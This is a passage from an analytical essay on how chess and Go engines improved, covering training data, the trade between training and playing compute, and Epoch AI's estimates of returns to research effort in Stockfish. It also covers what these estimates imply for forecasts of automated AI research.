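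The arithmetic uses small whole numbers, and an ordinary processor can handle dozens of them in one instruction. The method also suits alpha-beta search, which moves between closely related positions. It works less well for king moves. In most versions each input includes the king's square, so a king move can force the engine to recalculate everything.

Stockfish adopted NNUE in 2020 with version 12, which gained 168 points. That jump makes it harder to estimate the returns to research effort in that year.

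*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network's developers trained it on estimates from an earlier Stockfish with a hand-written evaluation. This training required no new human knowledge or human games. An engine evaluates a position more accurately after a search than without one, so a network trained on the searched estimates can evaluate positions better than the hand-written rules behind them.

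### Training data from Leela Chess Zero

Stockfish's developers later switched to data from a rival. Leela Chess Zero gets its training from a network of volunteers who contribute computing power, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes. Stockfish 16 was already using Leela's data in 2023. The release notes for the versions since then list these changes to the evaluation:

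| Version | Reported gain over the previous major release | Changes to the network | Changes to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.1 (2024) | up to 27 | Hand-written evaluation removed; small second network added for positions that are easily decided | |
| 18 (2026) | up to 46 | New inputs for which pieces are under threat | Automated, repeatable training on over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations |
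| 19 (2026) | up to 44 | New inputs for pairs of pawns; redundant threat inputs removed; second network retired | Training that allows for the rounding to small whole numbers; hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network |

The hand-written evaluation stayed in the program for more than three years after the network was added. The developers kept the small second network for less time than that, and removed it because it evaluated some positions badly. Stockfish's notes for version 19 list its removal as an improvement.

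None of these gains came from the network alone. According to Stockfish's notes, version 18 also had a heavily revised search, which adjusts the evaluation based on patterns it finds while searching, and it used modern processors better. The figures are also maximum gains, like those for earlier releases.

A test from August 2026 separates two effects that a release combines, the accuracy of the evaluation and its speed. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records that a developer changed the training procedure, mainly to save computing, and training became about 5% faster. The new network turned out to be more accurate but slower. Stockfish skips any totals that come out as zero, and the share of zeros had fallen from over 60% to about 51%. The gains below follow from the match scores by the Elo formula:

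| Condition | Games | Elo gain | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of nodes | 22,812 | +3.6 | 2.3 |
| Short time limit | 376,800 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Very long time limit | 139,242 | +1.0 | 0.8 |
| Longest time limit | 71,720 | +1.7 | 1.1 |

The new network's more accurate evaluation gained 3 or 4 points when both networks searched the same number of nodes, but its slower speed cancelled out the gain in short games. A little extra speed matters less in long games, so the new network was ahead there, and the developers adopted it. Whether the change counts as progress therefore depends on how much compute the engine has during play.

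### Trading training compute for playing compute

Few researchers have the computing power to train a chess or Go engine hundreds of times, so the cleanest experiments use smaller games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones varied the size of the network, the length of training and the size of the board, from 3×3 to 9×9. Training took about 500 GPU-hours in total.

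Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling. A network with twice as much training compute as its opponent should therefore score about 70%. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones also found that results on small boards predicted results on larger ones well.

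Jones then varied the number of nodes that each trained network could search during a game. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training compute allowed about 15 times less playing compute at the same strength, down to a search of one node. If 15 times more playing compute adds the same 500 points, each doubling adds about 130 points, similar to the gains in the middle of the chess ladders.

In this exchange, extra training replaces a larger multiple of the compute used during play, but whether it saves compute overall depends on how many moves the engine plays. If training uses as much compute as playing a million moves, ten times the training adds the equivalent of 9 million moves and cuts the compute for each later move to a fifteenth. The extra training therefore saves compute overall only after about 9.6 million moves. A popular engine may play that many quickly, but one built for a single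 match never will.

The exchange rate also affects the matches at unequal compute. If a developer trained the same Hex program for ten times as long, the old version would need about 15 times as much playing compute to match the new one. The new version's compute-equivalent gain would be about 15, even though the algorithm hadn't changed. A match involving a learned evaluation, like the one between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, can therefore count the effect of extra training compute as a software improvement. Christiano wanted to leave learned evaluations out for this reason.

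Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game about lining up five pieces. If two programs have training compute *C₁* and *C₂* and networks of the best size for it, the expected score of the program with *C₁* is

$$E_1 = \frac{1}{1 + (C_2/C_1)^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent α was 0.55 in both games, so ten times the training compute added 400 × 0.55 = 220 Elo points, and twice the compute gave an expected score of 59% against the agent trained with less. Neumann and Gros calculated an exponent of about 1.3 for Jones's Hex results. They could not explain the difference, which might come from the games or from Jones making networks deeper as well as wider. There is therefore no general rate for converting training compute into strength, and a rate for chess or Go would have to come from experiments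 on those games.

The best network size also grew with the budget, by a factor of about 4 for each tenfold increase in compute. If this trend holds at the budgets of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, their networks were far smaller than the best size. The trend comes from two simple games and much smaller budgets, so this is weak evidence that DeepMind chose the wrong network sizes.

More compute did not always help. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks on checkers and on Oware, an African board game, and above a certain size larger networks played worse. They had not reached perfect play, since Oware networks with different training settings were stronger. In both games, many different lines lead to the same few endings, so late positions are unusually common in the training data. The larger networks predicted these positions better and the more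 important early ones worse. Neumann and Gros suggest this explains the decline, though their evidence is mostly that the two effects occur together.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million human games, containing about 530 million positions, from the chess site Lichess. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position, giving 15.3 billion evaluations. This would have taken 24 years on a single processor. The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the evaluations. During a game, the network evaluates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest.

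The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost positions that programs play on, because the two groups rarely meet and so have poorly matched ratings, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The network tended to play aimlessly in completely winning positions, so when its top five moves all looked more than 99% likely to win, the program checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluations confirmed this, played Stockfish's choice.

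In a tournament among the programs, the network was 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that had produced its training data. Increasing its size from 9 million weights to 136 million added 234 points, but doubling it from there added only 40. In a smaller experiment that varied data and network size separately, lack of data limited the larger networks. With only 10,000 games, networks with 7 million weights or more overfitted (did well on the training positions but badly on new ones). With 100,000 games they no longer did, and with a million they did better still. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether closing the remaining gap to Stockfish would take more data, a larger network or a different design.

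Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team wanted maximum strength, so they designed the transformer in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) specifically for chess. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's networks were stronger than their own networks of similar size and needed less computation per position.

The table compares networks with and without search. Without search, each plays the move to which it gives the highest probability. The ratings in different rows come from different groups of opponents, so only the gains are comparable, and even those only roughly:

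| Network | Without search | With search | Search per move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3055 | 5185 | 5 seconds | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1777 | 2470 | 400 simulations | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2292 | 2858 | 400 simulations | 566 |
| Braun's 2026 engine (chess) | 1658 | 3251 | 100,000 simulations | 1,593 |

### Self-play for 43 dollars

The engine in the last row comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), a study of how strong an AlphaZero-style engine could become on a small budget. Braun trained it from random weights for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent, not counting the experiments needed to develop the method. The run produced 3.25 million games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million. Braun estimated the ratings from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13 with fixed numbers of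 nodes, so they are not directly comparable with CCRL ratings.

Some of KataGo's ideas carried over to chess. Braun kept global pooling, the forced trial of unusual moves, and starting with a small network and enlarging it. Varying the search from move to move did not help. Braun tried 600 simulations on a quarter of the moves and 150 on the rest. The quick searches took 43% of the simulations but produced no training examples of their own. They are valuable in Go because games are long and quick searches let more of them finish with the same computation. Braun's chess games lasted about 104 plies, and the value estimate was already learning well. An algorithmic improvement worth a factor of 1.37 in Go can therefore give no benefit in chess.

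Braun also used a network to predict how much each position would benefit from search, so that search could be used only where it was needed. With the same amount of computation, the training targets agreed better with those from a deep search, but the engines trained on them were 60 to 100 points weaker. Most of the study's other component tests used a single run or a fixed set of positions, and Braun does not estimate how much each part contributed to the final strength. Training the same engine for longer would probably add only tens of points, so Braun expects a large improvement to need a bigger network, deeper search during self-play or more new games.

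### Self-play turns compute into data

In Neumann and Gros's first study, the training compute of a self-play program is approximately

$$C = \text{positions generated} \times \text{simulations per position} \times \text{compute per simulation}$$

This leaves out the computation that updates the weights. The programs ran the network about 2,000 times to generate data for each time they ran it to learn from that data, so nearly all the training compute went into producing data.

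Data therefore has no fixed share of the progress. AlphaGo Zero learned everything it knew beyond the rules from its own games. If those games count as data, data can account for the program's entire rise from random play to superhuman strength. But anyone with the program and enough chips could generate the games again, so it is also consistent to count them as compute and attribute none of the rise to data.

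Algorithms also affect the amount of data. KataGo's varied search produced 2.7 times as many games from the same chips, and the ownership target made each game more informative. Counts of games and operations would show more data and no more compute, but the cause was a better method.

Stockfish's developers benefited from Leela's training compute without having to supply it. Volunteers' graphics cards generated the games that trained Leela's network. That network scored positions for Stockfish, and those scores trained the small network that Stockfish runs on an ordinary processor. CCRL tests Stockfish on its reference machine, so the whole gain appears as a software improvement. Nobody seems to have published a match between two versions of Stockfish that differ only in whether their training data came from Leela or from Stockfish itself.

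A more useful test is to withhold one input and compare the results. Jones's Hex results show the effect of training with less compute, and DeepMind's experiments show the effect of training without human games. Braun found that the quality of self-play data also matters. In an early version, Braun left the ends of long games out of the training data and searched them less deeply to save compute. The engine became poor at finishing games it was winning, and about 30% of its games reached the length limit unfinished. More than a third of the new training positions were then labelled with an unreliable estimate instead of a real result, which made the next network worse at finishing games. Generating more games in the same way would not have solved this. The engine recovered after several changes made at once, including full searches of the endings.

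Another gap in self-play is that an engine learns only about positions it reaches itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained opponents to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, and they beat it even though it is far stronger than any person. A likely reason is that they steered towards positions that rarely came up in KataGo's own games.

### Where human games helped

DeepMind tested how much human games helped by training a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict expert moves in games from the KGS Go Server. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-play version overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of a three-day run.

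Starting from human games still usefully reduces the training needed for anyone with much less compute, and in 2015 AlphaGo's self-play was not yet efficient enough to do without them. But a network trained to imitate people also learns their mistakes. The human-trained network was better at predicting expert moves, but this did not make it a better player.

It is harder to tell whether starting from human games still weakens a program after long self-play. AlphaGo Master used almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero, but with human games and hand-made inputs, and it beat top professionals in 60 online games without a loss. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89 games to 11. This suggests that the human games and hand-made inputs held Master back, but the result is not conclusive because the two programs' training also differed in other ways. Human knowledge of a game's rules and tactics can still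 help, since KataGo learned about one and a half times faster with its Go-specific inputs.

AlphaZero found the twelve most common human chess openings by itself, so it didn't need opening theory. Human games now serve mainly as a source of varied positions. Ruoss and colleagues used them this way and had Stockfish evaluate the positions. A network they trained to predict only Stockfish's best move in each position solved 66% of a set of chess puzzles, while one trained to predict the value of every legal move solved 83%. Most of that difference came from the number of training examples, since each position provides one best move but about 30 move values.

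Stockfish's developers use human games to choose starting positions for their tests. According to Stockfish's release notes, for version 16.1 they replaced the old set of openings with one ten times larger, taken entirely from the Lichess database.

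## Research effort and its returns: the Stockfish study

Paul Christiano wanted his matches between old and new engines to show how much human research achieves. A match measures what the research produced but not how much effort it took. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a field can keep its pace only by adding effort. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, compared progress with effort in several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, because the project publishes the engine's strength and the number of tests it runs.

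### The law of motion

They used an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

*A* is efficiency. A chess engine with A = 4 needs a quarter of the compute that the starting version needed for the same strength. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, such as 50% a year. *I* is the research effort at that moment, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed of growth.

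The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate of efficiency. If λ is below 1, the growth rate less than doubles, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how much harder progress gets as efficiency rises. If β is 0, progress doesn't get harder.

Suppose AI systems did all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. Software that was twice as efficient could run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* would be proportional to *A*. The right side of the equation then becomes a constant times A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, and the equation predicts infinite efficiency after a finite time. If λ is smaller, growth keeps slowing down. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially. Progress can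 therefore accelerate on its own only if the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is above 1.

Chess engines don't write their own code, so chess has never had this feedback. The Stockfish estimate can only show how quickly improvements became harder to find in one software project, not whether AI research resembles that project.

### The estimate

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted each rating gap ΔE into an efficiency factor of exp(ΔE/143), as a major Stockfish contributor recommended. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, averaged over the previous 30 days.

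Real progress is uneven, so they added random variation to the equation and looked for the exponents that made the actual record most likely. The variation could include sudden large gains, like the one from learned evaluation in 2020. They repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data to get the standard errors:

| | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
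| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

With these values, doubling the number of tests raises the growth rate by 31%, and doubling Stockfish's efficiency lowers it by 28%. If each doubling of efficiency also doubled the effort, growth would slow by only about 6% per doubling. The estimate of r is just over one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the data don't rule out a value above it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the result weak evidence against runaway growth, if AI research is like chess programming.

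The data give some evidence that testing effort matters. If effort had no influence (λ = 0), a result this strong would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. The same method failed this check when applied to the productivity of the US economy. The number of researchers and productivity rose together so closely that 67 yearly figures held about as much information for separating the two exponents as three independent ones would. Ratings and computing power caused the same difficulty in the regressions on chess programs.

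### Why the simple ratio gives 2.4

A quicker way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its tests by 23%, so the ratio is 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value.

The ratio of the growth rates equals r only once growth has settled to a steady rate. In the equation, rising efficiency lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and rising effort raises it. The two effects balance when β times the growth rate of efficiency equals λ times the growth rate of effort.

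By the fitted exponents, Stockfish was far from the balance at which its growth rate would hold steady. Its rising efficiency lowered the growth rate by 0.476 × 55, or 26% a year, while the extra tests raised it by only 0.392 × 23, or 9%. The growth rate should therefore have been falling by about 17% a year, towards a steady 19%. Dividing that 19% by the 23% growth in tests gives the fitted 0.83.

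An extreme case shows the flaw in the ratio. If volunteers had run the same number of tests every day since 2013, effort would not have grown and the ratio would be infinite. But the tests would still have found improvements, probably at a falling rate.

### Does 143 hold across the record?

The conversion treats 99 Elo points as one doubling of compute at every level of strength, although in most tests a doubling adds fewer points as engines get stronger. The 99-point figure comes from the Stockfish project's rule for small speedups in 60-second games.

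Matches with time handicaps offer a check, because they measure efficiency directly, with no conversion from Elo.

Correcting the conversion with their results changes r. If the true gain is the converted gain raised to the power *k*, then β falls to β/k, λ stays the same, and r becomes k × r. The last column applies this correction as if it held for the whole record:

| Versions of Stockfish | Elo gap | Gain by conversion | Gain from time handicaps | Corrected r |
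|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 13 | 631 | 83 times | 32 times | 0.65 |
| 14 and 17, 10-second games | 165 | 3.2 times | 6 times | 1.3 |
| 14 and 17, 60-second games | 164 | 3.1 times | 16 times | 2.0 |

The first row combines Hippke's handicap matches with the Stockfish team's own rating gap, and the two were measured under different conditions. The 16-fold gain is partly an extrapolation. Even so, the corrected values fall on both sides of 1, so the conversion matters more than the standard error of 0.15.

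The rows also suggest that the conversion overstates Stockfish's early progress and understates its later progress. That would make recent growth look slower than it was, and the slowdown would show up in the fit as ideas getting harder to find. This bias alone probably makes the estimate of 0.83 too low. Nobody seems to have refitted the equation using handicap matches throughout.

### What the test counts leave out

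The number of tests measures how many changes the volunteers' machines tried, but not how long developers spent thinking of and writing them. It is also an imperfect measure of compute, since some tests need far more games than others.

The count also omits work done outside the project. Stockfish's largest single gain came from an evaluation method developed for shogi, and Fishtest did not record the effort that went into developing it. A broader measure would include all research on game-playing programs. *Estimating Idea Production* notes that narrow measures often grow much faster than broad ones in a young field, so the choice of measure could change r a good deal.

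That gain, in 2020, also strongly influences the fit. To check the model, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho fitted it to the first 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The later data were about 16 times as likely under the version in which effort matters as under the version in which it doesn't. The researchers chose 80% so that the 2020 jump would fall in the first part. With an earlier cut-off, both versions would have predicted only small variation, and the comparison would have depended on which one happened to give the jump a higher probability. Jumps that large were also rare in simulations of the fitted model.

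The jump may also have made further progress easier. In Stockfish's tournament of its own releases with 5-second games, the engine gained 80 to 95 points from version 9 to version 11, in about two years, and more than twice as much from version 12 to version 15, in less than two years. The equation allows progress to get harder only smoothly, as efficiency rises, so it doesn't fit well with a new method that gives developers many new things to tune.

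Progress may also affect effort. Developers probably submit more tests when a new idea is working, which would make the fit overestimate λ. If they try harder when progress stalls, the fit would underestimate it. Economists usually handle this by finding an outside event that changed effort for unrelated reasons, such as a company lending the project thousands of idle computers. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho looked for a variable of this kind but didn't find one they trusted.

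### Other kinds of software

They also estimated r for four other fields. Computer vision covers programs that recognise images, and reinforcement learning covers programs that learn by trial and error. SAT solvers decide whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints. The chess interval here follows from the standard error:

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Ratio of growth rates | Estimated r | 90% interval |
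|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 15 months | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Chess has the lowest estimate of r, but the other estimates rest on much less data. For each of those, the study had only one average rate of progress and a yearly count of people publishing papers on the subject. It combined these with a very broad starting assumption, under which r could be anywhere from 0.03 to 37. A single average can't show whether growth was slowing, so these estimates stay close to the simple ratio. Stockfish's detailed record gave an estimate two thirds below its simple ratio, and detailed records might lower the other estimates by a similar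 amount.

The paper counts have a large effect on the estimated returns. SAT solvers improved more slowly than computer vision but have more than twice the estimated return, because the number of SAT authors grew by only about 9% a year, while the number in computer vision nearly doubled every year. The two-year doubling for SAT solvers is inferred from Moore's law and a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

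The feedback argument depends on software taking less compute to run. But the vision figure measures the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a program needs, so r = 1 is not exactly the right threshold for either.

### How forecasts of AI progress use the estimate

Later work on whether AI could speed up AI research has used these numbers differently. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, cites the study for returns of about 1.25 across fields including chess, and builds that figure into its default settings. This is 50% above the chess estimate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists chess at 0.8 but gives it less weight than computer vision, which is closer to the AI systems in question, and argues that r is probably above 1. Epoch AI gave chess the most weight because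 the chess data were the best. Relevance and data quality are both reasonable criteria, but they lead to different answers.

Progress could still be fast for a while if r were below 1. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles after one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

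Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central values were above 1, with wide uncertainty. They then tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on compute. Compute grew at a rate of 1.3 a year on a logarithmic scale, staff at 0.85 and the efficiency of language models at 1.1. With two thirds of the weight on compute, the return is

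$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

AI systems doing research would add labour but not necessarily computers for running experiments. If compute stays fixed and has two thirds of the weight in research input, only labour, with the remaining third, can grow, so the effective return falls by a factor of three, to about 0.3. If software progress were estimated at tenfold a year instead of threefold, both returns would double, but the return with fixed compute would still be below 1.

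This objection is a problem for applying the chess estimate to automated research. Stockfish's input was tests, which need computers. If AI systems wrote all the proposed changes but the volunteers supplied no more computers, the number of tests could hardly rise, and the fitted equation would predict little acceleration. How far extra labour can replace compute is unsettled. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this with data from four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

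Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could hold back millions of AI researchers, even with unlimited machines. Stockfish's λ of 0.39 describes modest changes in the number of tests, so it can't safely be extended to a sudden millionfold increase.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three factors is above 1. The factors are the return to research, how much research effort rises as AI improves, and how much AI's capabilities rise as software becomes more efficient. By their rough calculation, for the product to reach 1, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures the abilities of AI models, would have to make AI research 15% more productive. The actual figure has been around 9% since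 coding agents appeared, though it has been rising.

They cite the study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho for the more limited point that software ideas get harder to find. The chess data support this well, since β is seven standard errors above zero and no constant change to the Elo conversion would make it negative.

To estimate the size of the return, however, Cunningham and colleagues propose using the ratio of growth rates, which gave a result nearly three times too high for Stockfish. If it were equally wrong for AI, the threshold would be about 45% instead of 15%. The error is probably smaller for AI, because effort there has grown much faster. With the chess exponents, the gap between actual and steady growth takes about 11 years to shrink by two thirds when effort grows by 23% a year, and Stockfish's record is only about that long. If effort grew at the rate Ho and Whitfill calculated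 for OpenAI, it would take about two years.

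## What the game record implies about data or algorithms limiting future AI

The Stockfish project kept getting more computers from volunteers and more positions to train on, so its record can't show what happens when one input runs short while the others keep growing. AI forecasters have to consider that case because the scarce input may be a binding factor, meaning that its shortage limits progress and adding more of the others helps little.

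To test whether data or algorithms limit progress, we need to measure how much each input helps. Economists use the elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input grows by 1% and the others stay fixed. An input limits progress when its elasticity is large and the elasticities of the other inputs are close to zero.

Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which the limiting factor changes. In it, training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute. Making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but another tenfold improvement in the same process cuts it only to 50.5. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to that process has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, because nearly all the compute now goes to the other process.

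In this example, the improved process accounts for all the past progress, yet improving it further would add almost nothing. An input's share of past progress therefore doesn't show whether it will limit progress next. The estimates for chess, which put hardware's share of the gains anywhere from a third to two thirds, aren't enough on their own to answer that question.

Different factors have limited progress in games at different times. Before 2006, Go programs would have gained little from faster computers because they evaluated positions so poorly. Data was the limit when Ruoss and colleagues trained large chess networks on only 10,000 games. In checkers, top programs draw nearly every game, so better hardware, algorithms or data can't add much.

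### Chess progress with slower hardware growth

Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year while their computing power grew by 38% a year, doubling about every 26 months. Suppose that hardware growth halves, so that a doubling takes 52 months. How much progress slows depends on hardware's share of the gains, *h*, and on the fraction of software gains that needs new hardware, *d*. If that fraction slows in proportion to hardware, the yearly gain is

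$$37.6 \times \left(1 - \frac{h + d(1-h)}{2}\right)$$

The table gives the result in Elo points a year:

| Software gains that need new hardware | Hardware's share is one third | Hardware's share is two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 25 |
| Half | 25 | 22 |
| All | 19 | 19 |

If software gains don't depend on new hardware, the two hardware shares lead to forecasts that differ by 63 points after ten years. If all software gains need new hardware, progress halves whatever the share. A hardware share of one third, with half of software gains dependent on new hardware, produces the same slowdown as a share of two thirds with no dependence. The hardware share therefore matters no more to this forecast than *d*, the fraction of software gains that need new hardware, and researchers have measured *d* much less.

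The one-third share comes from eight years of Stockfish and the two-thirds share from fifteen years of Crafty, so applying either to the long-run average is an assumption. Both are compatible with other evidence. A one-third share implies 90 points for each tenfold increase in compute, close to the 93 that Thompson and colleagues found when they compared changes instead of levels. A two-thirds share implies 179, close to the 200 that the Deep Blue team expected.

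CCRL's list is evidence that *d* is well below 1 for the computers that engines play on, because its best engines kept gaining 20 to 40 points a year while the reference machine stayed the same for years at a time. But Stockfish's developers found many of those gains by playing millions of test games on computers that kept improving. Nobody has run a chess project for a decade with a fixed amount of testing compute, so *d* could be much larger for the hardware used in research.

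Some chess ideas, such as the stronger form of null-move pruning that Bob Hyatt tried in 1995, also worked only once machines became faster.

### Language-model software that needs more compute

The same kind of dependence seems to be much stronger in language models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a model's capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute:

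$$C = b + k \log F$$

A better method can raise *b*, which cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every budget, or raise *k*, which cuts it by a larger factor at larger budgets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a new one gains 12, and both score the same at some small budget. If the new method gets 100,000 times that budget, the old one needs ten times as much compute as the new one to reach the same score. If the new method gets ten billion times that budget, the old one needs a hundred times as much.

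Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such effects by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 budgets gives a factor of 352.

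Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The move to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both save more at larger budgets. The other changes saved about the same factor at every scale and together contributed only a factor of 2.6.

If 88% of chess software gains depended on new hardware in the same way, halving hardware growth would cut progress to about 20 points a year under either share. Gundlach and colleagues similarly conclude that algorithmic progress in AI may slow if shortages of energy or chips slow the growth of compute budgets, which have grown about fourfold a year for notable models.

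However, the extrapolation is long, from LSTM runs of fewer than 10^17 operations to the 2023 budget of 10^22. The two changes still accounted for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, but a trend measured on small models may not hold over five powers of ten. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) provides similar evidence from a different test, in which compute-dependent advances did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while the others helped at every scale.

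Scale dependence also makes the measured speed of progress depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design, so the series includes no new inventions. The models' efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Chess has a milder version of this problem, since software gains look much larger at modern strength than at the strength of a 1995 champion.

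### Two arguments about compute

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for compute in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge throughout the history of AI. Chess and Go were two of his main examples, and search and learning were the two methods he expected to keep improving with more compute.

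Go fits this argument well, since tree search and self-play replaced the programmers' hand-written rules and then the human games. Chess fits it less neatly. Stockfish dropped its hand-written evaluation, but it still leads the main rating list on an ordinary processor, using a search full of rules that people devised and tested. In Go, too, changes designed specifically for the game made KataGo learn 2.6 times faster. Human knowledge can therefore still save a lot of compute, even when it doesn't determine which approach wins.

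Sutton's argument assumes that compute keeps getting cheaper. If the most successful methods are those that make the best use of more compute, then software progress depends heavily on hardware, which puts AI near the bottom row of the projection. The essay therefore gives a reason to expect a large slowdown in AI progress if hardware growth slows.

Thompson and colleagues found that steady gains in all five fields they studied needed exponentially growing compute, with growth rates from 38% a year in chess to 145% in protein folding. Falling chip prices made much of this growth affordable. The cost of chess hardware peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov and then fell, while spending on Go hardware peaked in 2008, when MoGo used a supercomputer, and again in 2016 with AlphaGo. The researchers warn that if chips stop getting cheaper, the cost of each further gain will grow as fast as the compute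 it needs.

For chess and Go, part of this pattern comes from the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds by about 4, so the claim that ten times the compute adds 242 points also means that it quadruples the odds, which sounds less discouraging. Temperature error is measured on a linear scale, and each tenfold increase in compute went with a cut of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day forecasts. That result supports the warning better, although it also comes from a regression on two trends that moved together.

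### Whether chess is a fair sample

In 2013, Grace collected evidence from six fields, partly to judge how quickly algorithms might improve after human-level AI arrives. Christiano wrote *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* for a similar reason, and chess seemed a good place to look because it has an unusually long history and a consistent measure of performance.

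One commenter replied that these two advantages make chess a biased sample, because a field has a long, smooth record only if nobody solved it quickly and no single discovery transformed it. The commenter wrote that in some other problems one paper has cut the compute needed by twenty orders of magnitude, and in others nearly all the improvement has come from hardware. The commenter also called chess progress an accumulation of narrow tricks that would not teach us much about AI in general.

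In the same discussion, Christiano had answered the related objection that software progress in chess could not predict progress in neural networks, arguing that fields need not be identical for one to be evidence about the other. If doubling research effort doubled performance in several unrelated fields, it would be reasonable to expect something similar for neural networks, and to doubt it if such returns were rare.

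The reply is sound, but it requires several fields, and the commenter's point is about how researchers choose them. Choosing fields with long records excludes both sudden successes and fields where nothing improved. The average might still be accurate, but the fields will look more alike than they are. The low return to research that *Estimating Idea Production* found for chess is only weak evidence that chess is a slow field, because the data on the other fields are thin.

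The description of chess as a collection of tricks is less convincing, because alpha-beta pruning is a general method and learned evaluation gave Stockfish 168 Elo points in one release. Go had an even clearer breakthrough in 2006.

Two patterns in chess also appear independently in other fields, so it is reasonable to expect them in AI generally. The first is that the gains from different improvements overlap. When Hyatt removed search rules from Crafty, their combined value was smaller than the sum of what each added alone. Gundlach and colleagues found the same thing in language models, where a set of improvements that should have multiplied to a factor of 21.7 gave only 7.9 together. The second is that software gains are larger at higher levels of performance, which holds in chess, image recognition and language models.

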